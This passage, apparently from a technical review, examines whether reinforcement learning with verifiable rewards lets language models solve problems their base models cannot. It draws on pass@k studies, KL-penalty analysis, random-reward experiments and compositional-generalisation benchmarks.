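| Examples in the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples gradually withdrawn | 80.9% | 26.3% |

With GRPO alone, the model learned to write valid Q, but its programs seldom solved the problem. The examples made little difference without training, so the gain came from combining the two. The outside information for the Q task was a set of 50 verified programs. For a separate set of puzzles, GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning in the examples. On a word-sorting task, the trained model's reasoning closely followed GPT-5.2's method of looking up character codes. With a different training algorithm, the approach reduced success on a matrix puzzle from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent.

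Lu and colleagues used stronger models to help split hard problems into parts. For each of 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed every time, they added one easier, related problem and its solution to the prompt. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average success rate rose from zero to 46.9 per cent. It could evidently do most of the reasoning itself once it had seen the right kind of step.

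To make training problems, the stronger models wrote harder versions of the parts and combined them, and Lu and colleagues kept the new problems that gpt-oss-120b solved some of the time. Training on these raised its average on eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8 per cent, but selecting problems of suitable difficulty from the original collection raised it to 67.0 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain. These tests had a limit of 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the gain from the new problems shrank to 1.5 points, so the model had probably learned in large part to finish sooner. On 47 harder competition problems, the gain was still 10.9 points with the longer limit.

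For programming, *SWE-growth* (2026) chooses training tasks by the gap between a stronger model's success rate and the student's. This method also depends on outside help, since the stronger model must be able to solve the tasks.

### Remedies that use what the model already has

Chen and colleagues split problems into parts without help from a stronger model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to break a question into sub-questions, rewarding it if another model then reached the right answer at least once. They gave these sub-questions as hints to a second copy on questions it usually failed, and trained it to produce the successful solutions without the hints. The hints were short and vague. For example, one hint for a question about how many students belong to two clubs only suggested using set theory.

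The model averaged 26.5 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 23.4 per cent with GRPO. Three other models gained less, between 0.7 and 1.2 points. The method used no outside teacher, although the checker still needed the stored answers. These results support the idea that a model may have the pieces of a solution but fail to put them together.

A model can also reuse past attempts. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a copy of a base model in the usual way, then starts again from the same base with the trained copy as a guide. Whenever the new model picks a token to which it gives at least 1.6 times the probability that the trained copy does, the software redraws that token from the trained copy. It does this in only one of the 16 answers in each group, for the first 60 steps, and that answer counts only if it passes.

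With Qwen3-8B, the method's average single-try score on three maths competitions was 49.7 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for DAPO. With an older 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for replaying whole past solutions and 40.6 per cent for DAPO. The method adds no outside text, but it requires a complete earlier training run, and the quality of that run's output limits how well it can guide the model.

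Starting with easier problems is perhaps the most natural remedy. If practice on an easy problem raises the success rate on a hard one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the share of useful groups rises from 1.6 to 81 per cent. The easy problems can come from the existing collection, or the model can write them, as in *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026). *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined the most helpful "stepping stones" for 100 hard problems. Some used smaller numbers or a special case, and others involved a lemma that the full solution needed.

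Qu and colleagues found that practice on easy problems often didn't carry over to hard ones. When they added 256 easy problems to their 256 hard ones, the model's single-try success on the hard problems fell from 13.6 to 8.2 per cent, and with about 1,000 easy problems it fell to 2.2 per cent. They attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already bring rewards and does little for the others. They mixed the easy and hard problems together, so the result doesn't show whether starting with the easy ones would help. But the same model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 49.6 to 61.9 per cent, so that exam alone would have made adding easy problems look like a clear improvement.

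## Do models trained with verifiers solve problems their base models cannot?

Training can raise a model's score on a single try by enabling it to solve new problems or by making it more reliable on problems it used to solve only occasionally. To distinguish between the two, researchers give the base model and the trained model many tries at each problem. They compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers passes, averaged over all the problems in a test. If the base model catches up when *k* is large, training has mostly added reliability.

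### How two curves can cross

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After training, it always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Tries per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at about 80 tries. A user who takes the first answer would much prefer the trained model, but someone with a reliable checker and 256 tries would do better with the base model, which has solved nearly every problem by then.

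In practice, researchers draw *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* that pass, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no pass. With one pass among four answers, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50 per cent. At the right-hand end of a curve, where *k* equals *n*, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, and many of the hardest are solved or missed by chance. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single lucky answer there adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

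### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their maths models were mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For most curves, they sampled between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models led with one try (*k* = 1), but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

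They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

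Single-try success on the test problems almost tripled, while the number of them the model could solve in 256 tries fell by about 43.

The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

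Yue and colleagues claim that the base models win at large *k* on every benchmark, but their figures show exceptions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they tested models trained with six different algorithms, and all six beat the base model at *k* = 256 by 0.2 to 1.2 points, or one to six problems. Every model scored above 96 per cent.

They also found that the base model assigned high probability, token by token, to the trained model's solutions, and took this as evidence that it could already produce them. They checked only two problems. The measure also averages over tokens, so it shows that the solutions are written in a style familiar to the base model, but not how often the base model would reach a correct one.

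Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation, unlike current RLVR, can extend a model's reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained by reinforcement learning with a checker, so some of what was new to the small model may have come indirectly from a checker.

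### Lucky guesses

In the maths experiments, the checker looks only at the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that ignored the question and guessed at random 1,000 times would have a pass@1000 of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A base model can do better, since it can often estimate roughly how large the answer should be.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the written reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model trained from it, DAPO-Qwen-32B, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. The base model again caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, but when the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of tries on both the 2024 and the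 2025 AIME. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because its problems appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training data.

There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers had another language model judge each one several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The reasoning had to be complete as well as accurate. This could count against a base model that skips steps, so part of the gap may reflect how fully each model writes out its work. The trained model had little or no advantage on three other tests. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it was trained on maths problems with whole-number answers.

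The theoretical part of the paper explains how a checker that never reads the reasoning can still improve it. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 10 per cent, and the model reasons soundly in one answer out of five. On average, GRPO then gives a sound solution an advantage of about +1.5 and a flawed one about −0.4. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning and some of the model's answers already pass.

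Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for five of six in the AIME. They also argue that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the curves crossed in programming too. Guessing probably explains much of the base models' late rise on the AIME, but it can't easily explain the result for code. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Wen and colleagues dispute that result as well, claiming in the abstract that RLVR can extend what models solve in both mathematics and coding (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*).

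### The invisible leash

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, offer a reason why training might stay inside the base model's range. A model trained on its own samples can't learn an answer that it never samples. Their first theorem states that if the base model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the trained model will too. Standard networks never assign exactly zero, so a second theorem uses a small threshold instead. It assumes that training never samples a correct answer from below the threshold, which leaves only the pushes against wrong answers to change that answer's probability. Those pushes can multiply it by at most

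$$e^{2\eta TK}$$

where η is the step size, *T* the length of the answer in tokens and *K* the number of training steps. Wu and colleagues argue that any finite multiple of a small enough number is still negligible. But this multiple can be enormous. With η = 10⁻⁵, an answer of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 steps, it is *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so the theorem allows almost any increase. The proof also ignores the effect of passes on other problems, which change the same weights.

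Their measurements are more informative than the theorem. They sorted problems by whether the starting model, the trained model or both could solve them, mostly with 4,096 or 8,192 tries for maths and 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
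| Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model failed more problems that its base model had solved than the reverse. Chance alone would produce about equal numbers in each direction, so it doesn't explain the imbalance for the ProRL models.

The counts of problems gained and lost also depend on how many there were to gain or lose. Version 1 of ProRL-1.5B started from a model that had solved 2,563 problems and failed 841. It lost 163 of the first group (6.4 per cent) and gained 36 of the second (4.3 per cent), so the rates differ much less than the counts. Random guesses would also hit a given AIME answer at least once in 8,192 tries with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, so the starting model's lead on the 2024 exam, 93.3 to 83.3 per cent,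 is weak evidence about reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. After learning to imitate written solutions, the model solved 49 problems on an olympiad benchmark that it hadn't solved before training, and lost 25 that it had. With reinforcement learning, it gained 25 and lost 61. These results support Yue and colleagues' contrast between distillation and RLVR.

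### What a penalty for leaving the base model allows

The GRPO formula in the previous section includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. It is possible to work out exactly how much improvement such a penalty allows. Let *p* be the reference model's success rate on a problem and *p*′ the trained model's. The checker scores every pass the same, so the cheapest way to raise *p*′ is to scale up all passing answers by one factor and scale down all failing answers by another. The penalty then depends only on the two success rates, and training maximises

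$$p' - \beta\left[p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right]$$

where β is again the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p*′ is zero:

$$1-\beta\left[\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]=0$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

So the best the model can do is multiply its odds of passing by *e*^(1/β). Wu and colleagues derive the same reweighting for complete distributions of answers. With β = 0.2, the factor is *e*⁵, or about 148. If the trained model then becomes the new reference and training starts again, the odds grow by the same factor in each round:

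| Success rate at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |

One round makes a rare success common, but a one-in-a-million success remains too unlikely to be practical. Resetting the reference removes that limit, as does using a weak penalty. At the β of 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the factor would be *e*¹⁰⁰⁰.

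All of this assumes that the model produces some passing answers during training. Even if all 5.3 million answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had gone to one problem with a one-in-a-million success rate, only about five would have passed at that rate. The practical barrier for the hardest problems is therefore finding the first successes, because the penalty needn't stop the model from building on them.

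Practice on other problems may help a model find solutions that it almost never produced before. If a model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it writes the whole proof correctly about once in a million tries. If easier problems teach it to get each step right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 12 per cent of tries, although the checker has never accepted a proof of that problem before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds new reasoning this way, by improving the model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve.

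### Why training loses problems

The formula raises the success rate on every problem with any chance of success, so at its optimum pass@k can't fall for any *k*. The losses must come from something the formula leaves out. A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily prevent these losses. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight answers per problem. If one of the eight passes, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It can also worsen performance on other problems,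 because it makes the model favour a few ways of answering. By the end of training, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight accounted for 64 per cent of the training weight, up from 16 per cent at the start.

Much of this training barely improved even single-try accuracy. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Stopping at the fifth pass would have produced a model that was almost as good with one try per problem and better with 256.

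After the same kind of training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, and pass@256 on the difficult tests rose above the base model's. Basic GRPO provides no training signal on such problems (see the previous section). Here each failure scored −1, so training could presumably make the model's usual wrong answers less likely and leave more probability for answers it had not tried.

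*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a compatible explanation. When a model very rarely solves a problem, it gets almost no reward for that problem, while its successes on other problems keep narrowing the range of approaches it tries. The rare correct approach can disappear before training reinforces it enough. On this view, a fall in pass@256 shows that training lost some solutions, but it doesn't rule out that training also found new ones.

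### Longer training

In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL researchers suggested that earlier experiments had often stuck to a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin. They tested the second point by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and periodically resetting the reference copy, as in the three-round calculation above. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

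This project produced the ProRL models in the table of gains and losses, and four of the people who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* had worked on it. After training, single-try accuracy on five maths tests averaged 65.4 per cent, up from 54.5 per cent for the starting model. The clearest gains in reach came on a few kinds of puzzle, such as colouring a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour. Wu and colleagues think the starting model already had the parts of these solutions and training taught it to combine them. That would still take a model beyond its text in the second sense, which is combining known skills in a new way.

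Some apparent gains came from formatting. The starting model could write a correct palindrome as "k h g a g h k" and fail because the checker didn't expect the spaces. When Wu and colleagues corrected for such mismatches, their puzzle results differed from those ProRL reported.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), most of the gain from a short training run also came from better formatting. Training for another 2,000 steps from the apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even under lenient marking, so longer training improved more than the format. The researchers also picked out 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. These problems were easy, though, and the base model already solved them on 23.5 per cent of single tries.

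Nearly all of these studies used small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its base version and found two phases. By their account, a "discovery" phase expands the range of problems the model can solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase then refines how it works within that range. If so, both sides of the dispute could be right about different parts of one training run, and a study that compares only two snapshots of a model may miss this.

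### When random rewards work

Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5 models, which can improve without any useful feedback. In the 2025 experiment "Spurious Rewards", researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable verifiers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model got nearly three-quarters of the improvement without a working checker. Llama and OLMo 2, a fully open family of models, improved little or got worse.

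Random rewards can have a consistent effect because of the clipping in GRPO. If increases in a token's probability are capped at 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the cap, because a 20 per cent increase would take it above 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. For this Qwen model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it with maths.

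Others attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on this Qwen model but found no similar benefit for Llama. Qwen improved even when training rewarded wrong answers. The official chat format had also sharply lowered Qwen's scores before training, so part of the gain may be a recovery from that drop.

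*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, where it found no sign of memorisation, accuracy rose only slightly. The gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which again suggests an effect of format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's listed sources. This makes contamination of the reinforcement learning data unlikely, but the model could still have seen the test questions.

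Two later studies narrow down when the effect occurs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reproduced it in Qwen with a narrow set of prompts. In OLMo models, random rewards on narrow maths prompts severely reduced performance on school word problems but left general knowledge intact. Random rewards on broad prompts reduced performance in every area tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two versions of OLMo 2, from different stages of its training on text, the same answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so the effect depends on what the model has already learned as well as on which answers happen to earn a reward.

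Contamination can inflate both a trained model's improvement on single tries and its base model's score at *k* = 256, since a memorised answer has to appear only once in the 256 tries. MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5 are therefore weak evidence on either side of the dispute over whether trained models can solve problems their base models cannot.

### The newest comparisons

Studies from 2026 point in different directions, even when they use large *k*:

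| Study | What training added | *k* | Change in pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Broke & Why | RLVR | 64 | −3.4 points |
| Cai and colleagues | RLVR | 256 | −0.5 points |
| Cai and colleagues | RLVR and a few solutions from a teacher | 256 | +9.8 points |
| AuXSpec | RLVR | 256 | +10.6 points |

In the first result, from *What Broke & Why* (2026), training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. The drop in pass@64 amounts to one of the test's 30 problems, so the result is weak evidence of another crossing.

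Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three maths benchmarks in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary RLVR lowered scores by 0.5 points on average, but individual results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on MATH-500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME. A study of only one of these two models could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of the other.

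Their alternative method trains a model on problems near the limit of its ability. Each round uses 10 problems that the model solves only after dozens of tries and 10 that it can't solve in 256. The model learns to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then goes through RLVR. After three rounds, the five models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that their base versions had failed, but failed 38 that the base versions had solved. This suggests that very little outside text may be enough to supply the first successes, but it doesn't show that a checker can do the same alone, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model.

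Two studies outside competition maths found larger gains without such a teacher in the comparison. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information, starting from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds, the trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen, and it had improved at every number of attempts tested. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show whether the starting model would catch up, since many of the curves in mathematics had not yet crossed at that point.

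The strongest new evidence that this training lets models solve more problems comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. *AuXSpec* compared the model just before and just after reinforcement learning. With 256 tries per problem, the model solved 85.7 per cent of the problems before and 96.3 per cent after. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting version did not, and missed one that the starting version solved. The trained version also did better with eight tries than the starting version did with 256.

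The difference from competition maths may come from how much the starting model had already practised each subject. ProRL argued that RLVR does little to extend what a model can solve in subjects where the base model is already well trained, and does more elsewhere. Competition problems are plentiful in training text, and formal program specifications are probably much rarer. The starting model might still solve some of the 33 problems with more tries, since the gap between the two versions narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points when *k* doubled from 128 to 256. But by then the trained version had only 11 problems left to solve, so it had little room to widen the gap.

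## Can a verifier teach a skill that was absent from the training text?

Scores on public benchmarks can't show whether a verifier taught a model a new skill, because outsiders seldom know what was in the base model's training text. If a model trained with a verifier solves a competition problem that its base model failed 256 times, it may have worked out a new method, or it may have recovered one from a web page that appeared once in the training text. Even when developers publish that text, as a few do, it is hard to check for a skill. Software can find a particular sentence among trillions of tokens, but it can't find every passage that might teach a way of reasoning.

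*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement about RLVR arises because researchers don't know which basic skills a model started with, so they can't tell which ones the checker added. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that can't appear in any training text, while others train a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. But invented tasks are tidier than real mathematics, and small models may not behave like large ones.

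### Practising skills separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate maths problems along with their answers. They distinguish three ways of going further than the practice problems, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's classification of creativity:

- Exploratory: using a known method on a bigger case. The model practises counting rectangles in an octagon, then has to count them in a 12-sided polygon.
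- Compositional: combining methods learned separately. The model practises finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- Transformative: dropping a familiar method for a different one.

In one transformative example, the model practises counting the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can make, which it can do case by case. The test asks for the number of words of length *n* when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Counting case by case takes longer as *n* grows, but there is a shortcut. Three letters make 3ⁿ words of length *n*, and only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 for *n* = 5. The shortcut is new relative to the practice problems, but textbooks on counting teach it.

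The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model started at 30 per cent, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points respectively. The model also got much better at the separate skills in the compositional tests, but in almost all cases it still couldn't combine them. Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings, and on one type, finding the rank of a matrix, it fell after training.

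So OMEGA supports the claim that verifiers can take a model beyond its training text in the sense of solving new problems of a known kind, up to moderate difficulty. Before the compositional tests, though, the checker had never rewarded the model for combining skills.

### Rewarding combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried adding that reward in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string, with uninformative names such as `func_2`. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the code of one function at a time and worked out its output on various inputs. They kept the correct reasoning, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on the result, so that it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a checker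 comparing its final answer with the true output.

One test problem asks for `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`. The calculation goes from the inside out:

1. `func_2` removes vowels, so "htoek" becomes "htk".
2. `func_14` doubles every character, which gives "hhttkk".
3. `func_10` alternates between lower and upper case, starting with lower case, which gives "hHtTkK".

The first stage taught the model all three rules, but it contained no problem in which one function's output became another's input. With 25 functions there are 25³ = 15,625 possible chains of three, before counting the different inputs. Three versions of the model answered as follows:

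| Training | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | hToEk | The model alternated the case of the original word and stopped. |
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | hTk | It removed the vowels and alternated the case, but skipped the doubling. |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | hHtTkK | It got the right answer, after a detour in which it doubled the letters of the original word. |

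The tests used functions that had not appeared in the second stage. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent. Practice on single functions left both near zero. For chains of one or two, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of tries grew, as in the studies of pass@k on public benchmarks. But for chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024 tries.

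Yuan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on the same pairs through several rounds of filtering with the checker, and it improved by less than one point on chains of three, so the checker alone didn't produce this result.

They then tried Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17 per cent of the three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. Neither version practised Countdown during reinforcement learning. A model that had practised pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

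Llama had surely read plenty of computer code with functions inside functions, so its training text already contained the general idea of working from the inside out, though Yuan and colleagues call composition a new skill. The first stage may have hidden this ability, because it rewarded the model for explaining one function and stopping. Before the second stage, most of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the other functions. Practice on pairs may have partly restored this ability and extended it to functions that the model knew only by name. That is still a new combination of known skills, and the results for chains of five suggest that the practice also took the model beyond the effective support it had after the first stage.

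Later work found similar gains on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4 per cent after training on joined pairs, against 40.3 per cent after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks, which is consistent with OMEGA's failures.

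The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora followed a model as it learned Countdown. The model went on to solve problems with more numbers and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but it mastered balanced expressions, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), before deeply nested ones. It remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)).

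The first combinations also have to be easy enough for the model to solve some of the time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to chains of four string functions, and accuracy stayed below 3 per cent. After supervised training on compositions, a model started at about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50 per cent with half as many training tokens.

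### Starting with no successes

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that a base model always failed. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles inspired by Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites. The researchers made up new puzzles and a new programming language for solving them. Programs in this language are made of pullers, which remove the colour at the front of the tape and send the robot down a path that depends on that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end.

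In one family of puzzles, a factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 tries at each, but solved all of them after training.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every answer failed, so the researchers began by rewarding the share of unit tests that a program passed. Even a factory that accepts every robot gets some of this reward, because it passes all the tests in which acceptance is correct. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For roughly 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of answers passed, and then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Machine learning researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

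The model may have had a small chance of success at the start despite its 12,800 failures. With a 1 in 5,000 chance on every puzzle, it would fail that many times in a row about 8 per cent of the time. Still, it went from succeeding extremely rarely, at best, to succeeding almost every time, which is the clearest case here of a model leaving its base model's effective support. It did have something to build on, because the prompt explained the language, the unit tests gave partial credit, and the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard computer science topic that the model had probably read about.

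The recipe failed on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off while complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on other puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if those puzzles had a similar structure. Practice at matching patterns of colours led to near-complete mastery, whereas equally difficult practice at reading colours as binary digits did not.

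DELTA also suggests that models don't always need to practise combinations. In a second set of tasks, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised six features separately, including gravity and moving boxes. Afterwards it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two of these features, up from nearly zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine, because a programmer can put a module for gravity and one for a moving box in the same simulator. OMEGA's combined problems instead require merging two lines of reasoning. In DELTA too, the model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

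### Training on known text

All these experiments started from models whose training text was mostly unknown. Zhang and colleagues removed that uncertainty by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, which took between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Their checker accepted a solution only if every step and the final answer were correct.

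On problems as long as those in the training text, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, but only if the model practised at its "edge of competence", which here meant problems with 11 to 14 operations. The base model could occasionally solve these. Practising them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed.

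This fits what ProRL argues, that RLVR extends what a model can do mainly in subjects where the base model had little training. However, the evidence here comes from very small models.

Another experiment varied the setting of the problems, such as a zoo or a school, while keeping the same underlying arithmetic. The models had seen problems of up to 20 operations in a common setting, but at most two-operation problems in a rare one. When the rare setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the training text, reinforcement learning did not teach the models to solve longer problems in it. When the rare setting made up 1 per cent, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in it, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. One per cent is a small share, but in a training text of 10 billion tokens it amounts to 100 million tokens.

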